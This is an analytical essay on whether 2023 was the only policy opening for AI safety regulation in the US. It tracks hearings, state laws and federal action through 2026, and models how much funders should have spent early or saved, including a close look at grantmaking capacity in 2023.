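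Congress also continued to hear testimony on AI after 2023. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2025, compared with five in 2017. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight held by one Senate subcommittee, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Three took place in 2023 and three in 2024, so this subcommittee, at least, did not lose interest.

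Such counts matter because rising government attention makes serious policy change more likely, according to Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006) in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*. They write that modern research has refuted political scientists' earlier suspicion that governments paid attention to many subjects on which they meant to do nothing.

A count of AI bills mixes very different subjects. Leach's three hearings from 2023 dealt with rules, principles and legislation for AI in general. Two of the three in 2024 were about journalism and election deepfakes, and only the last, with former insiders from AI companies, was about AI more broadly. According to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, most state efforts in 2025 dealt with practical matters such as state agencies' use of AI and the protection of consumers and children. Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing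 intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, but nothing on catastrophic risk. A legislator who mentions AI to demand more data centres also adds to the total.

Public concern did not fade either. Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who did rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. Stanford HAI found that optimism and nervousness about AI both rose worldwide in 2025. These polls don't show whether people care enough about AI to change their vote. But Downs would have expected the public to get bored, and that would have been wrong for at least the first few years.

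### Appetite for rules fell

The largest funder in the field nevertheless thought that the opening had at least partly closed. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that 2024 saw "less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023". He pointed to the veto of a California bill, the failure of the Senate's AI Insight Forums to produce meaningful legislation, and a better organised and more vocal lobby against AI safety regulation. His admission that he had not predicted opposition on this scale makes his account more credible, since a funder has little to gain from admitting this. However, blaming the political climate is also a convenient way to explain a disappointing year.

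His examples do not all support the same conclusion. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to assess the risks of their most expensive models before releasing them, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Both chambers of the state legislature passed it in August 2024. No American legislature had come close to passing such a bill in 2023, so legislators' interest in regulating AI had arguably grown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September after an intense campaign against it by companies, investors and some academics. The veto looks much more like a result of organised opposition than of politicians losing interest.

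Some federal politicians did make up their minds. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another order, which HaystackID's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* describes as deregulatory. In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, renamed it the AI Action Summit and, in Berger's view, sidelined safety. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

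This was roughly what Wasil had feared, but Republicans were less united than their leaders. In mid-2025 Republicans in Congress added a clause to a large budget bill that would have blocked state regulation of AI for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many Republicans who did not want Washington to regulate AI companies were unwilling to stop their own states from doing so. In December Trump issued an executive order meant to curb state rules, but an executive order cannot simply cancel a state law, as an act of Congress can.

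The clearest change was that the opposition grew stronger. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored that state's bill on advanced AI and was running for Congress. The fund had more than 500 times as much as the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy together spent on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. Other donors set up groups on the opposite side, and Anthropic gave one of them $20 million in early 2026. But a donor who wanted to match the opposition needed money that could be spent on elections, and most of the field's money in 2023 was charitable.

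Stanford HAI found that the industry's share of congressional witnesses on AI has also risen, from 13% to 37%. Most of the witnesses in Leach's six hearings came from the technology industry too, and three of those hearings took place in 2023, when the opening was supposedly at its widest. The people who might later oppose regulation were therefore already testifying, and some of them were asking for regulation at the time.

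Shortly after the 2024 election, the policy researcher Anton Leicht concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the policy window had been too small for people's ambitions. He counted SB 1047 as a failure that left behind a "galvanized opposition", and warned that Biden's order was in danger, which proved correct within seven weeks. He thought the bill's critics had kept up their opposition even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. He expected them to return as soon as anyone proposed another safety law, and to be more effective because they now knew one another and had practised their arguments. Berger was also unsure whether advocates had brought this on themselves.

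The next year was a fair test of Leicht's forecast. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and much of that bill's legal liability for harm. In December New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

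Leicht was therefore right that the opposition would last, but it did not become strong enough to stop legislation. Two large states passed laws aimed specifically at catastrophic risk, which no state had done in 2023. The laws were weaker than their sponsors had first proposed, and it is hard to know how much of this was due to lobbying. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 on grounds other than cost to industry and had asked a group of experts for advice on a replacement, so an advocate might reasonably describe SB 53 as either diluted or better prepared.

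Premise 2 looks about half right for 2024 and 2025. The White House was willing to act on catastrophic risk for little more than a year after Biden's order. But politicians did not lose interest in AI, and the states became more willing to legislate.

### The opening of 2026

The federal government changed direction again under Trump, who had revoked Biden's order. In June 2026 he signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. This was formally voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, described the result as a licensing system in practice in *The Many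 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked for licences in 2023 without success. Three years later, an administration that began as an opponent of AI regulation had arrived at something similar without a vote. This counts against the idea that people don't change their minds once they are made up. Leong dated the new opening to the Hugging Face hack in July, but the Commerce Department had acted a month earlier, which makes it hard to attribute the opening to a single event.

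Congress has moved more slowly. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's, Senator Adam Schiff's and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Schiff's would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The proposals are far more detailed than the framework Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023, but none has become law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has one Republican backer. Kingdon might have said that the proposals are now ready and the problem is widely recognised, but the politics is still uncertain.

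Opinion polls suggest that voters would not oppose AI policy. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). These questions are worded differently from Pew's, so the results cannot extend Pew's series, but it would be hard to argue from them that the public is no longer concerned.

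### Whether 2023 was the only shot

The people who expected in 2023 to get only "one shot" at Congress were wrong, if the phrase is taken literally. Congress passed up the first opportunity, but three years later its members were considering stronger proposals than any they had seen in 2023. A funder that had saved some money would have found politicians willing to listen to the people it funded.

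The openness of 2026 does not show that waiting would have been fine, because some of it may be a product of work that people did in 2023. The Commerce Department, for instance, set up an AI Safety Institute after Biden's order, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 but kept it. Leicht thought such institutes were the most valuable thing to come out of the first opening, because they built expertise while making few enemies. Matthew Barnett thinks new AI systems move politicians far more than campaigners do, which would imply that the second opening was coming anyway. Nobody can rerun the three years without the campaigners, so how much credit they deserve is largely guesswork. People who did the work often say that it made the difference, and a sceptical donor should discount those claims somewhat.

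A later opening may also be less favourable. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued in 1980 that the "greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" a society introduces a technology, and that its choices then become fixed in equipment, investments and habits. A limit on the size of training runs would have upset a handful of companies in 2023. By 2026 it would have threatened enormous investments in data centres, which a super PAC was ready to defend. The change from SB 1047 to the weaker SB 53 could be an early example of delay leading to weaker policy.

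Waiting also makes some things easier. Leicht points out that a law against dangers that do not yet exist imposes its costs immediately but delivers its benefits later, so opposition forms before support does. He also thought that advocates had lost credibility when early warnings about AI and engineered diseases made the danger seem too urgent to some decision-makers. By 2026 officials could examine far more capable systems, and the case for regulation relied less on forecasts. The strength of the current bills suggests that this advantage of waiting has been at least as important as Winner's problem, though that judgement would have to change if all three bills fail or if Congress passes them with as little substance as their critics want.

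The federal government's new role so far falls short of the public, lasting system of safety rules that some people wanted in 2023. It rests on an executive order and on export controls, which a president can loosen as quickly as he tightened them. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. The administration was also refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in November 2026.

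How much someone in 2023 could count on a second opening depended mostly on when they expected dangerous AI. If openings arrive at random, on average once every three years, the chance of at least one in the next *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*/3). If a law also needs two years to pass and take effect, an opening in the last two years before dangerous AI arrives is too late. Under these assumptions, someone who expected dangerous AI in ten years had eight usable years and a 93% chance of another opening in time. With a five-year timeline, the chance was 63%. With a three-year timeline, it was 28%, so calling 2023 the "only shot" was a slight exaggeration, but the fear behind it was reasonable.

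The rate of one opening every three years is barely more than a guess, since it comes from the gap between 2023 and 2026. The future rate may well be higher, because more capable systems will probably cause more accidents, and Leicht expected moderate harms to raise awareness without any help from advocates. He thought that people who believed 2023 was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder for binding rules, because what they won was too weak to last. Those who expected further openings had gone in "too hard and fast". He preferred the second view, but he conceded that his case for patience is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, since the smaller accidents that would create the next opening might never happen.

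## When spending early beats saving

Nobody in 2023 knew that Washington's interest in AI risk would revive in 2026, so funders had to decide how much to spend during the 2023 opening and how much to save for another that might never come. Premise 3 of the closing-window argument holds that the same resources would achieve more during the opening than later. A funder who accepted this premise still had to decide how much to spend early, because it could be true of the first million dollars spent in 2023 and false of the fiftieth million.

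Before ChatGPT existed, researchers had studied how quickly donors should give their money away, and their answers ranged from about 1% to about 35% of a fortune each year.

### The case for patience

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, argued for waiting much longer than most donors do. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) interviewed him for 80,000 Hours about funds that might invest for a century or more before giving anything away.

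Trammell assumed a donor who cares as much about people in the future as about people today. Most investors are less patient, and markets pay them to wait, so a patient donor can earn the same return without minding the delay. American shares had returned over 7% a year on average for a century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. He also thought that later donors would know more about how to do good, and that the most important moment to act probably lay in the future.

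Trammell offered a rule of thumb for a donor living at a fairly typical time. If returns to spending are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, the donor should spend a share of the fund each year equal to the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. Humanity might die out, a government might seize the fund, or its trustees might abandon its purpose. If those chances add up to 1% a year, the donor should spend 1% and invest the rest. Trammell guessed that donors in effective altruism were spending about 5%, which seemed a little high to him. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would decide he should have recommended saving less.

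He made an exception for AI. If AI capable of transforming society was coming within about a decade, he agreed that there was a "very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". If it was further off, he thought it was unclear whether to spend early or save, partly because AI might itself make savings more productive. His work was therefore a weak argument against people who spent quickly in 2023 because they expected such AI soon.

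Danger alone, however, is a weak reason to hurry. Wiblin and colleagues discussed a 1% yearly risk of extinction from unstoppable rays from space. In Trammell's framework, this would raise the best spending rate by only one percentage point. A donor should spend heavily when money can reduce the danger more now than later, which is premise 3's claim about 2023.

Some objections to patient philanthropy apply mainly to causes other than policy. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion at once to poor people who then invest it themselves, which would leave a foundation with less reason to hold and invest the money for them. In policy, politicians' attention may run out, and nobody can invest it for later use as they could money.

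### A model of spending on AI safety

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, published a month before ChatGPT's release, Cook and Corlouer (2022) concluded that spending should be much less patient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder buys some research and some influence, and invests the rest. Influence means control over how AGI develops, through personal contacts or by passing policy. Research loses 3% of its value a year, but influence loses 25%, so half is gone in less than three years. Influence also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. They guessed that a dollar bought 40% less influence in 2022 than in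 2015, and that the price would eventually reach 50 times its 2015 level.

Research and influence together make up the field's preparedness. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. Its approximate results for average yearly spending between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were these:

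| Even chance of AGI by | Safety is easy | Safety is of medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The authors estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. Compared with spending a steady 4%, the best schedule improved the chance of success by 39% in the most favourable case and by less than 2% when safety was hard and AGI distant. The values in the bottom right corner of the table are low because a funder that can only reach the flat start of the curve, and has decades left, does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

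These results rest on around 40 inputs. Tristan Cook, who supplied the estimates, wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, "sometimes no more". His estimate of the available money was a bigger problem, because more than half of the $32.3 billion he attributed to effective altruism belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks. Cook had also assumed that the movement's money was growing by 20% a year. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, his figures imply growth of about 6% a year since 2015. In the paper's tests, a smaller fortune and slower growth both lower the best spending rate.

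At the end of November 2022 Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs from ranges instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate fell to between 4% and 6% a year, or about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards if the rate could change once. Those rates are still above what funders were spending, but far below 35%. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year even if AGI is likely to come soon. The post describes the model as wrong, though perhaps not in ways that matter.

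Cook and Corlouer also tried a version in which the funder owns a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use them up on work whose benefits soon fade, such as a lobbying push that calls in every favour. The funder should at first use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year if AGI is likely around 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if the median date is 2030. The heaviest use came after AGI's most likely arrival date. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* called this "super counterintuitive" and possibly a reason to reject the model. Cook and Corlouer's explanation was that the movement would still be growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. Another comment was that their 2% yearly allowance for other catastrophes was far too high, and a lower one would favour saving.

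For premise 3, the important gap is that the model leaves out sudden rises in political interest, such as a year when senators start asking for briefings, and the chance that such interest returns later. Influence instead becomes steadily more expensive. The model therefore supports spending early because competition will grow, not because politicians will lose interest.

### Two openings and one budget

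A much simpler model can include a second opening. Suppose a funder has one budget and two occasions to spend it, now and at a later opening. Let *a* be the value of work now, *b* its value at the later opening, and *q* the chance that the later opening comes in time to matter. Saved money is worth nothing if that opening never comes.

The model also needs an assumption about returns. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy assumes they are logarithmic when it lacks clear data. Under that assumption, if the money in a field falls by 1%, the next grant should do about 1% more good, because funders pay for the best projects first.

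If the funder spends a share *s* now, and investment multiplies the rest by *R* before the later opening, the expected value is:

*a* ln(*s*) + *qb* ln(*R*(1 − *s*))

The funder should increase *s* until the last dollar does as much expected good now as it would later. That happens when *a*/*s* = *qb*/(1 − *s*), so the best share to spend now is:

*s* = *a*/(*a* + *qb*)

Some illustrative values give these results:

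| Value of work now and later | Chance of a later opening in time | Best share to spend now |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 67% |
| Equal | 90% | 53% |
| Three times as high now | 50% | 86% |
| Three times as high now, then halved by haste | 50% | 75% |
| Three times as high later | 50% | 40% |

Spending most of a budget early requires only a modest assumption. If work is equally valuable on both occasions, any doubt that the later one will come pushes the early share above half. But a 67% share is far from the whole budget. Under the rough assumptions that gave someone with a three-year timeline a 28% chance of another opening in time, a funder who also thought work in 2023 was three times as valuable should still have kept nearly 9% for later. The formula can never recommend spending everything. It uses a logarithm, which makes having nothing to spend infinitely bad, so nobody should take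 the last few per cent seriously.

Moderate mistakes also do little harm. In the first row of the table, a funder who splits the money evenly instead of spending 67% now loses the equivalent of about 5.5% of the budget. A funder who spends 90% now loses the equivalent of 18%. Someone unsure about *a*, *b* and *q* in 2023 therefore risked more by making an extreme choice than by being somewhat wrong.

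The last row describes a funder who thinks the field was not ready, as Akash Wasil's lack of draft legislation suggested. If a finished bill would make the same meetings three times as useful at the next opening, and there is a 50% chance of that opening, the funder should save 60%.

### Why investment growth drops out

The growth factor *R* does not appear in the formula for the best share. If savings double before the next opening, the funder has twice as much to spend then, but the value of the last dollar halves because the money goes further down the list of projects. These effects cancel exactly, so a 2023 funder with logarithmic returns could not use a rising stock market to justify saving, although growth would make the saved money more useful.

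Trammell's rule leaves out the interest rate for the same reason, and his 1% comes from the same arithmetic with more opportunities to spend. If a second later opportunity has a 30% chance of coming in time, the best share in the first row falls from 67% to 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.3), or 56%. If an equally good opportunity comes every year forever, with a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the later probabilities add up to 99 and the best share is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. So patient and hurried donors may disagree only about how many more opportunities there will be.

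Other assumptions about returns give slightly different answers. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling yearly spending on influence buys only 15% more influence. Suppose the two-period model uses those returns, with equal values in both periods and an even chance of a later opening. The best share to spend early is then 70% if savings do not grow and 63% if they quadruple, so growth changes the answer only modestly.

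How a funder divides its money between now and later matters far more if success requires a minimum sum. A campaign that needs $6 million to get a bill through a committee may achieve nothing with $5 million, so a funder with $10 million who splits it evenly might pay for two failures. The funder can instead decide whether to spend now by comparing *a* with *qb* directly. A funder too poor to run the campaign might reasonably invest until it can. Politics probably has some thresholds like this, which is a good reason not to apply the logarithmic formula to a single campaign.

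### A campaign or lasting capacity

Instead of saving, a funder could have prepared for another opening by spending its money in 2023 on durable capacity.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a campaign is worth 3 now and nothing later. The same money spent on capacity is worth 1 now and would be worth 4 at a later opening, but only 70% of the capacity survives until then. If the probability of a later opening is *q*, the expected value of capacity is 1 + (0.7 × 4 × *q*), or 1 + 2.8*q*. The campaign is worth more if *q* is below about 0.71.

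The rough estimates of *q* from different timelines fall on both sides of that threshold. Someone who expected dangerous AI in ten years, with a 93% chance of another opening in time, should value the capacity at 3.6 and prefer it to the campaign. With a five-year timeline and a 63% chance, the capacity is worth about 2.8, slightly less than the campaign. With a three-year timeline and a 28% chance, it is worth only 1.8.

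The rate of survival matters as much as the politics. If 90% of the capacity survives, the campaign is the better choice only when *q* is below 0.56. If half survives, capacity can at best match the campaign, and only if another opening is certain. Cook and Corlouer guessed at decay rates that would leave 47% of influence and 91% of research after three years. On those figures, a funder should prefer the campaign to a network of contacts however likely the next opening is, but should prefer research to the campaign if *q* is above 0.55. These were quick guesses, so the result is mostly a reason to find out how well each kind of capacity lasts.

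A campaign may also have lasting benefits. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* that work aimed at AI arriving soon builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI arrives late. People who learn to lobby in a hurry might likewise keep the skill. If the campaign's lasting benefits are worth 0.5 at the next opening, the break-even chance rises from 0.71 to 0.87. Forethought adds that some work for longer timelines would suffer if delayed, which is a reason to start building capacity early.

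A funder can also pay for both. If each has logarithmic returns, the funder should divide the money in proportion to their expected values. The campaign would get 56% of the money if the chance of another opening is 50%, and 46% if the chance is 90%. A funder who can split a grant would therefore move only a few million dollars when the chance crosses the break-even point, rather than switch entirely from one option to the other.

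### Other people's money

The argument so far assumes a single funder, but the value of a grant also depends on what other funders spend. Before FTX failed, Open Philanthropy expected Bankman-Fried's foundation to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reducing catastrophic risks. Berger wrote that the collapse cut the funding Open Philanthropy expected in the field by more than half, and so more than doubled the value it expected from each remaining dollar.

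This also makes investment growth relevant to the decision again. A small funder barely changes total spending, so it should put all its money wherever a dollar does the most good. It should save only if its investments will multiply by more than *a*/(*qb*) times the factor by which other funders' total spending multiplies before the next opening. If *a* and *b* are equal and there is an even chance of another opening, its savings must multiply by more than twice that factor. For example, if other funders' spending rises tenfold, its savings must grow more than twentyfold.

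In 2026, donors were debating whether to spend early or save. The philosopher William MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve one another very quickly by doing AI research. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he and Tom Davidson discuss why most philanthropic money should wait until then. Investments might grow 10 to 100 times, and AI workers could do jobs that organisations struggle to fill today. In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away about 5% of its budget before the end of 2029.

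Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argued for 30% to 50%. People who expect an intelligence explosion already own shares in AI companies, so a donor's savings will grow no faster than the money of people who will soon start donating. A donor whose $1 billion is half of all giving this year could wait until it grew to $10 billion, but by then it could be only 1% of a $1 trillion total. A reader of the post quoted a harsher reply by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought that by the time the savings had grown, people would either have already lost control or have plenty of money.

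MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that new money may crowd out old, and that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. MacAskill also worries that giving money away well may depend on real-world experience that AI labour can't speed up. That worry seems especially strong in policy, where a new organisation has to earn the trust of people in particular offices.

New money has already begun to appear. Anthropic's shares started trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their stakes, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) reports a rough estimate that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Most of it may go to causes such as global health, and many employees cannot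 sell most of their shares until spring. But 1% of that sum would be $370 million a year, about eight times what Open Philanthropy's database shows for AI safety in 2023.

Few funders in 2023 could have predicted such sums. With hindsight, these sums are probably the best argument for premise 3. A dollar was worth more in 2023 partly because so few other people were giving, and this would have been true even if politicians' interest had never changed.

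Funders may also respond to one another. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) stresses that a patient donor has to consider how its schedule affects what others spend. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) develops the point for donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases it analyses, impatient donors pay for everything early and patient ones pay for everything later. The impatient donors gain by moving first, since they can spend freely and leave the later years to others. A general appeal to spend quickly could therefore be right for the field but wrong for an individual donor. If the field as a whole should spend 67% now and the other funders are already spending 80%, one more funder should save everything it has.

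### Harm, learning and the chance of another opening

Halving *a* accounts for hasty work achieving less, but not for it doing damage. Suppose the campaign worth 3 now would also reduce the value of work at the next opening by 1. The break-even chance then falls from 0.71 to 0.53, so a funder who thinks another opening is slightly more likely than not should choose capacity.

A grant may also harm people who had no part in it. When money from FTX seemed plentiful, Open Philanthropy helped pay for Wytham Abbey, a grand building near Oxford, as a venue for events. Berger later regretted not objecting, because the purchase became a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt the reputations of many uninvolved people. But he accepted that a grant could look poor later without having been a mistake. If all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected money has halved, he thought, it was spending too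 cautiously before.

Learning can be a reason to wait or to spend early. Trammell counts it among the strongest reasons to wait, and in the two-period model it raises *b*. If a few years of study would double the value of later work, the best share to spend now falls from 67% to 50% in the case of equal values and an even chance. But Carol N argues that donors also learn by giving, because they can see which grants worked, and Wasil learned what congressional staffers wanted by meeting them.

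Waiting for more information can also become a habit. Open Philanthropy began considering lead poisoning in poorer countries as a possible cause to fund in 2019 and commissioned a report that came out in 2021, but did not give the subject its own budget until 2023. Berger wrote that each postponement had seemed reasonable by itself, but that together they made "a painfully long delay".

Finally, a funder has some control over *q*. Early work might make another opening more likely by keeping a few legislators interested, or less likely by turning one party against the subject. If a campaign raises *q* but spends all its money and exhausts its staff, it gains nothing from the next opening unless someone else still has the resources to use it.

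Policy could also change *q* by delaying dangerous AI. Cook and Corlouer left this out of their model because they doubted that funders could do much about it, especially if AGI was close. If they were wrong and a law turned a three-year timeline into a five-year one, the chance of another opening in time would rise from 28% to 63%, under the same rough assumptions about how often openings come. That would more than double the expected value of whatever the field had saved.

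## Whether money could become good work in time

A funder that wanted to spend most of its budget in 2023 needed good work to fund. Premise 4 of the closing-window argument is that the field could turn extra money and staff into useful work before politicians lost interest. That depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money it can turn into good work in a given time.

A field may be short of money, people who can judge grants, or people who can do the work. Suppose funders have $50 million, their staff have time to assess $30 million of applications, and $20 million of those are good. A new donor's $10 million would achieve nothing that year. In practice, grantmakers who are short of time can exceed these limits by making bigger grants or asking fewer questions. The money then goes out on schedule, but more of it pays for projects that waste it or do harm.

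### The shortage of cash

Money ran short just before politicians became interested. Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had quickly become a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, but it disappeared when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Berger recalled that some of its grantees had made plans around promised money that never arrived. Open Philanthropy's available assets also fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and by March 2024 they had regained only about half of the loss.

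In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for what it then called longtermist work, which included AI risk and biosecurity (Karnofsky 2022, *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*). It said it would still consider urgent requests and keep its existing commitments. The pause was in force when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy lifted the pause around the new year, with a higher funding bar. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explained how staff had set it. They ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, plus some from FTX's funders, by asking which of any two they would keep if they could make only one. They sorted the list into tiers and looked for a cut-off that would give a sustainable yearly budget. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted would have passed the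 new bar outright. Another 30% would have passed under certain conditions, such as when the grant took little time to investigate.

Karnofsky wanted a budget that would spend the available capital over 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the starting sum each year empties a fund in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% empties it in about 50. He thought spending could roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace, which implies that Open Philanthropy was then spending around 4% a year. At that rate the money would never run out, and the rate was near the bottom of the recommended range from Cook and Corlouer's models. Karnofsky had tried to calculate the value of present grants against future ones, and had seen others try, but he did not trust the results enough to overrule his colleagues' judgement.

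The Long-Term Future Fund was shorter of money. Bergal (2023) reported in *April 2023* that applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The fund had also raised its bar enough to exclude 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022. That summer Linch (2023), one of the fund's managers, calculated that it should spend $6.2 million over the next six months but could expect only $2.1 million in income. Open Philanthropy had replaced its guaranteed funding with a match of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

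The appeal worked fairly quickly. By 13 September donors had given about $1.1 million, which the match raised to $3.3 million, and Linch thought the fund was no longer very short of money for that period. Open Philanthropy had paid out its full match by 21 December, according to *EA Funds organisational update* (2023).

In July, Wentworth (2023) wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good projects, not money, but that this had reversed within a month or two. He was writing about alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend, and he admitted that his evidence was mostly word of mouth.

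The cash shortage was therefore real, but one large donor could have ended parts of it. The Long-Term Future Fund's $4.1 million gap was about 0.5% of what Open Philanthropy gave away in a year. Open Philanthropy held back partly because both organisations wanted to be more independent of each other, so that small projects could criticise the largest funder without fearing for their income. That aim was reasonable, but it meant phasing out the smaller fund's guaranteed support in a year when many applications were coming in.

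### A fund designed for speed

Lightspeed Grants was the field's most deliberate attempt to give out money quickly. Oliver Habryka, who ran it, had spent more than five years evaluating grants for other funds. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants* he complained that applicants could wait months for an answer, often with no updates. Part of the delay came from "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first.

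His solution was to have about five evaluators work at the same time and let a computer program combine their choices. Each evaluator estimated how much good each project would do with its first dollars and with further ones. If four evaluators each wanted to give the same organisation $1,000, it received $1,000 in total, and each of the four got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The program repeated this until almost nothing was left to return. Funders decided how much to entrust to each evaluator, and could withdraw after seeing the results.

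Applicants in a hurry could also ask for a "venture grant". A separate group of evaluators could approve these immediately, without waiting for the main round, and Lightspeed would later raise or cut each evaluator's budget based on how well their grants turned out.

The round opened in early June 2023 and closed to applicants on 6 July. On 29 July Lightspeed told the more than 200 people who had chosen the faster track that the track was over and any grant would now come from the main round. It promised decisions in mid-August and money by the end of the month. On that schedule, a programme designed for speed would take nearly three months from announcement to payment, and recipients would still have to do the work, with the first Senate forum only two weeks later.

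Lightspeed received about 600 applications requesting around $150 million in total. Nonlinear's network of funders received about 500, and the two pools probably overlapped a good deal. These totals are a better measure of how many people wanted money than of how many could use it well. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of Lightspeed applications that he would have funded by the standards he had used elsewhere, and thought he might have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time. By his estimate, at least 80% of the money requested was for projects below his bar, though he also expected to have to turn down many projects above it.

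More money arrived during the round. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists Lightspeed recommendations worth $9.62 million, nearly twice the original budget, for 95 recipients. The first batch totaled about $5.7 million, and the second included some projects that Lightspeed had at first rejected.

Most of the money went to technical research, training and small research groups. The largest recommendations were $493,000 for Orthogonal and about $473,000 for FAR AI, both of which do alignment research. Judging by the project names, less than a fifth went to policy, law and campaigning combined, including $404,200 for work on AI safety litigation and $250,000 for the Campaign for Responsible AI. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* also credits Lightspeed with some of the new center's first funding. Three grants to people campaigning for a pause or moratorium, including $30,000 under Colbourn's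 name, came to about $139,000, or less than 1.5% of the total.

Lightspeed is weak evidence about whether policy work could absorb money quickly. It showed that a fund could find dozens of researchers who were ready to start and pay them within a season. But most of them were going to work on technical questions, for which senators' interest that autumn mattered little.

The same records allow a rough comparison of quick decisions with slower ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund held its own round alongside Lightspeed's, and let individuals make early "speculation grants" before its main group of advisers had finished deliberating. These early grants, together with one that Tallinn made on his own to a research group at MIT, exceeded what the group later recommended by $2.51 million, about 12% of the $21.29 million total. Wytham Abbey, whose purchase Berger came to regret, got an early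 grant of $275,000, while Lightspeed's evaluators recommended $76,000 for it and the fund's group recommended nothing. The excess gives some idea of how much money quick decisions can waste, though the group may have been wrong.

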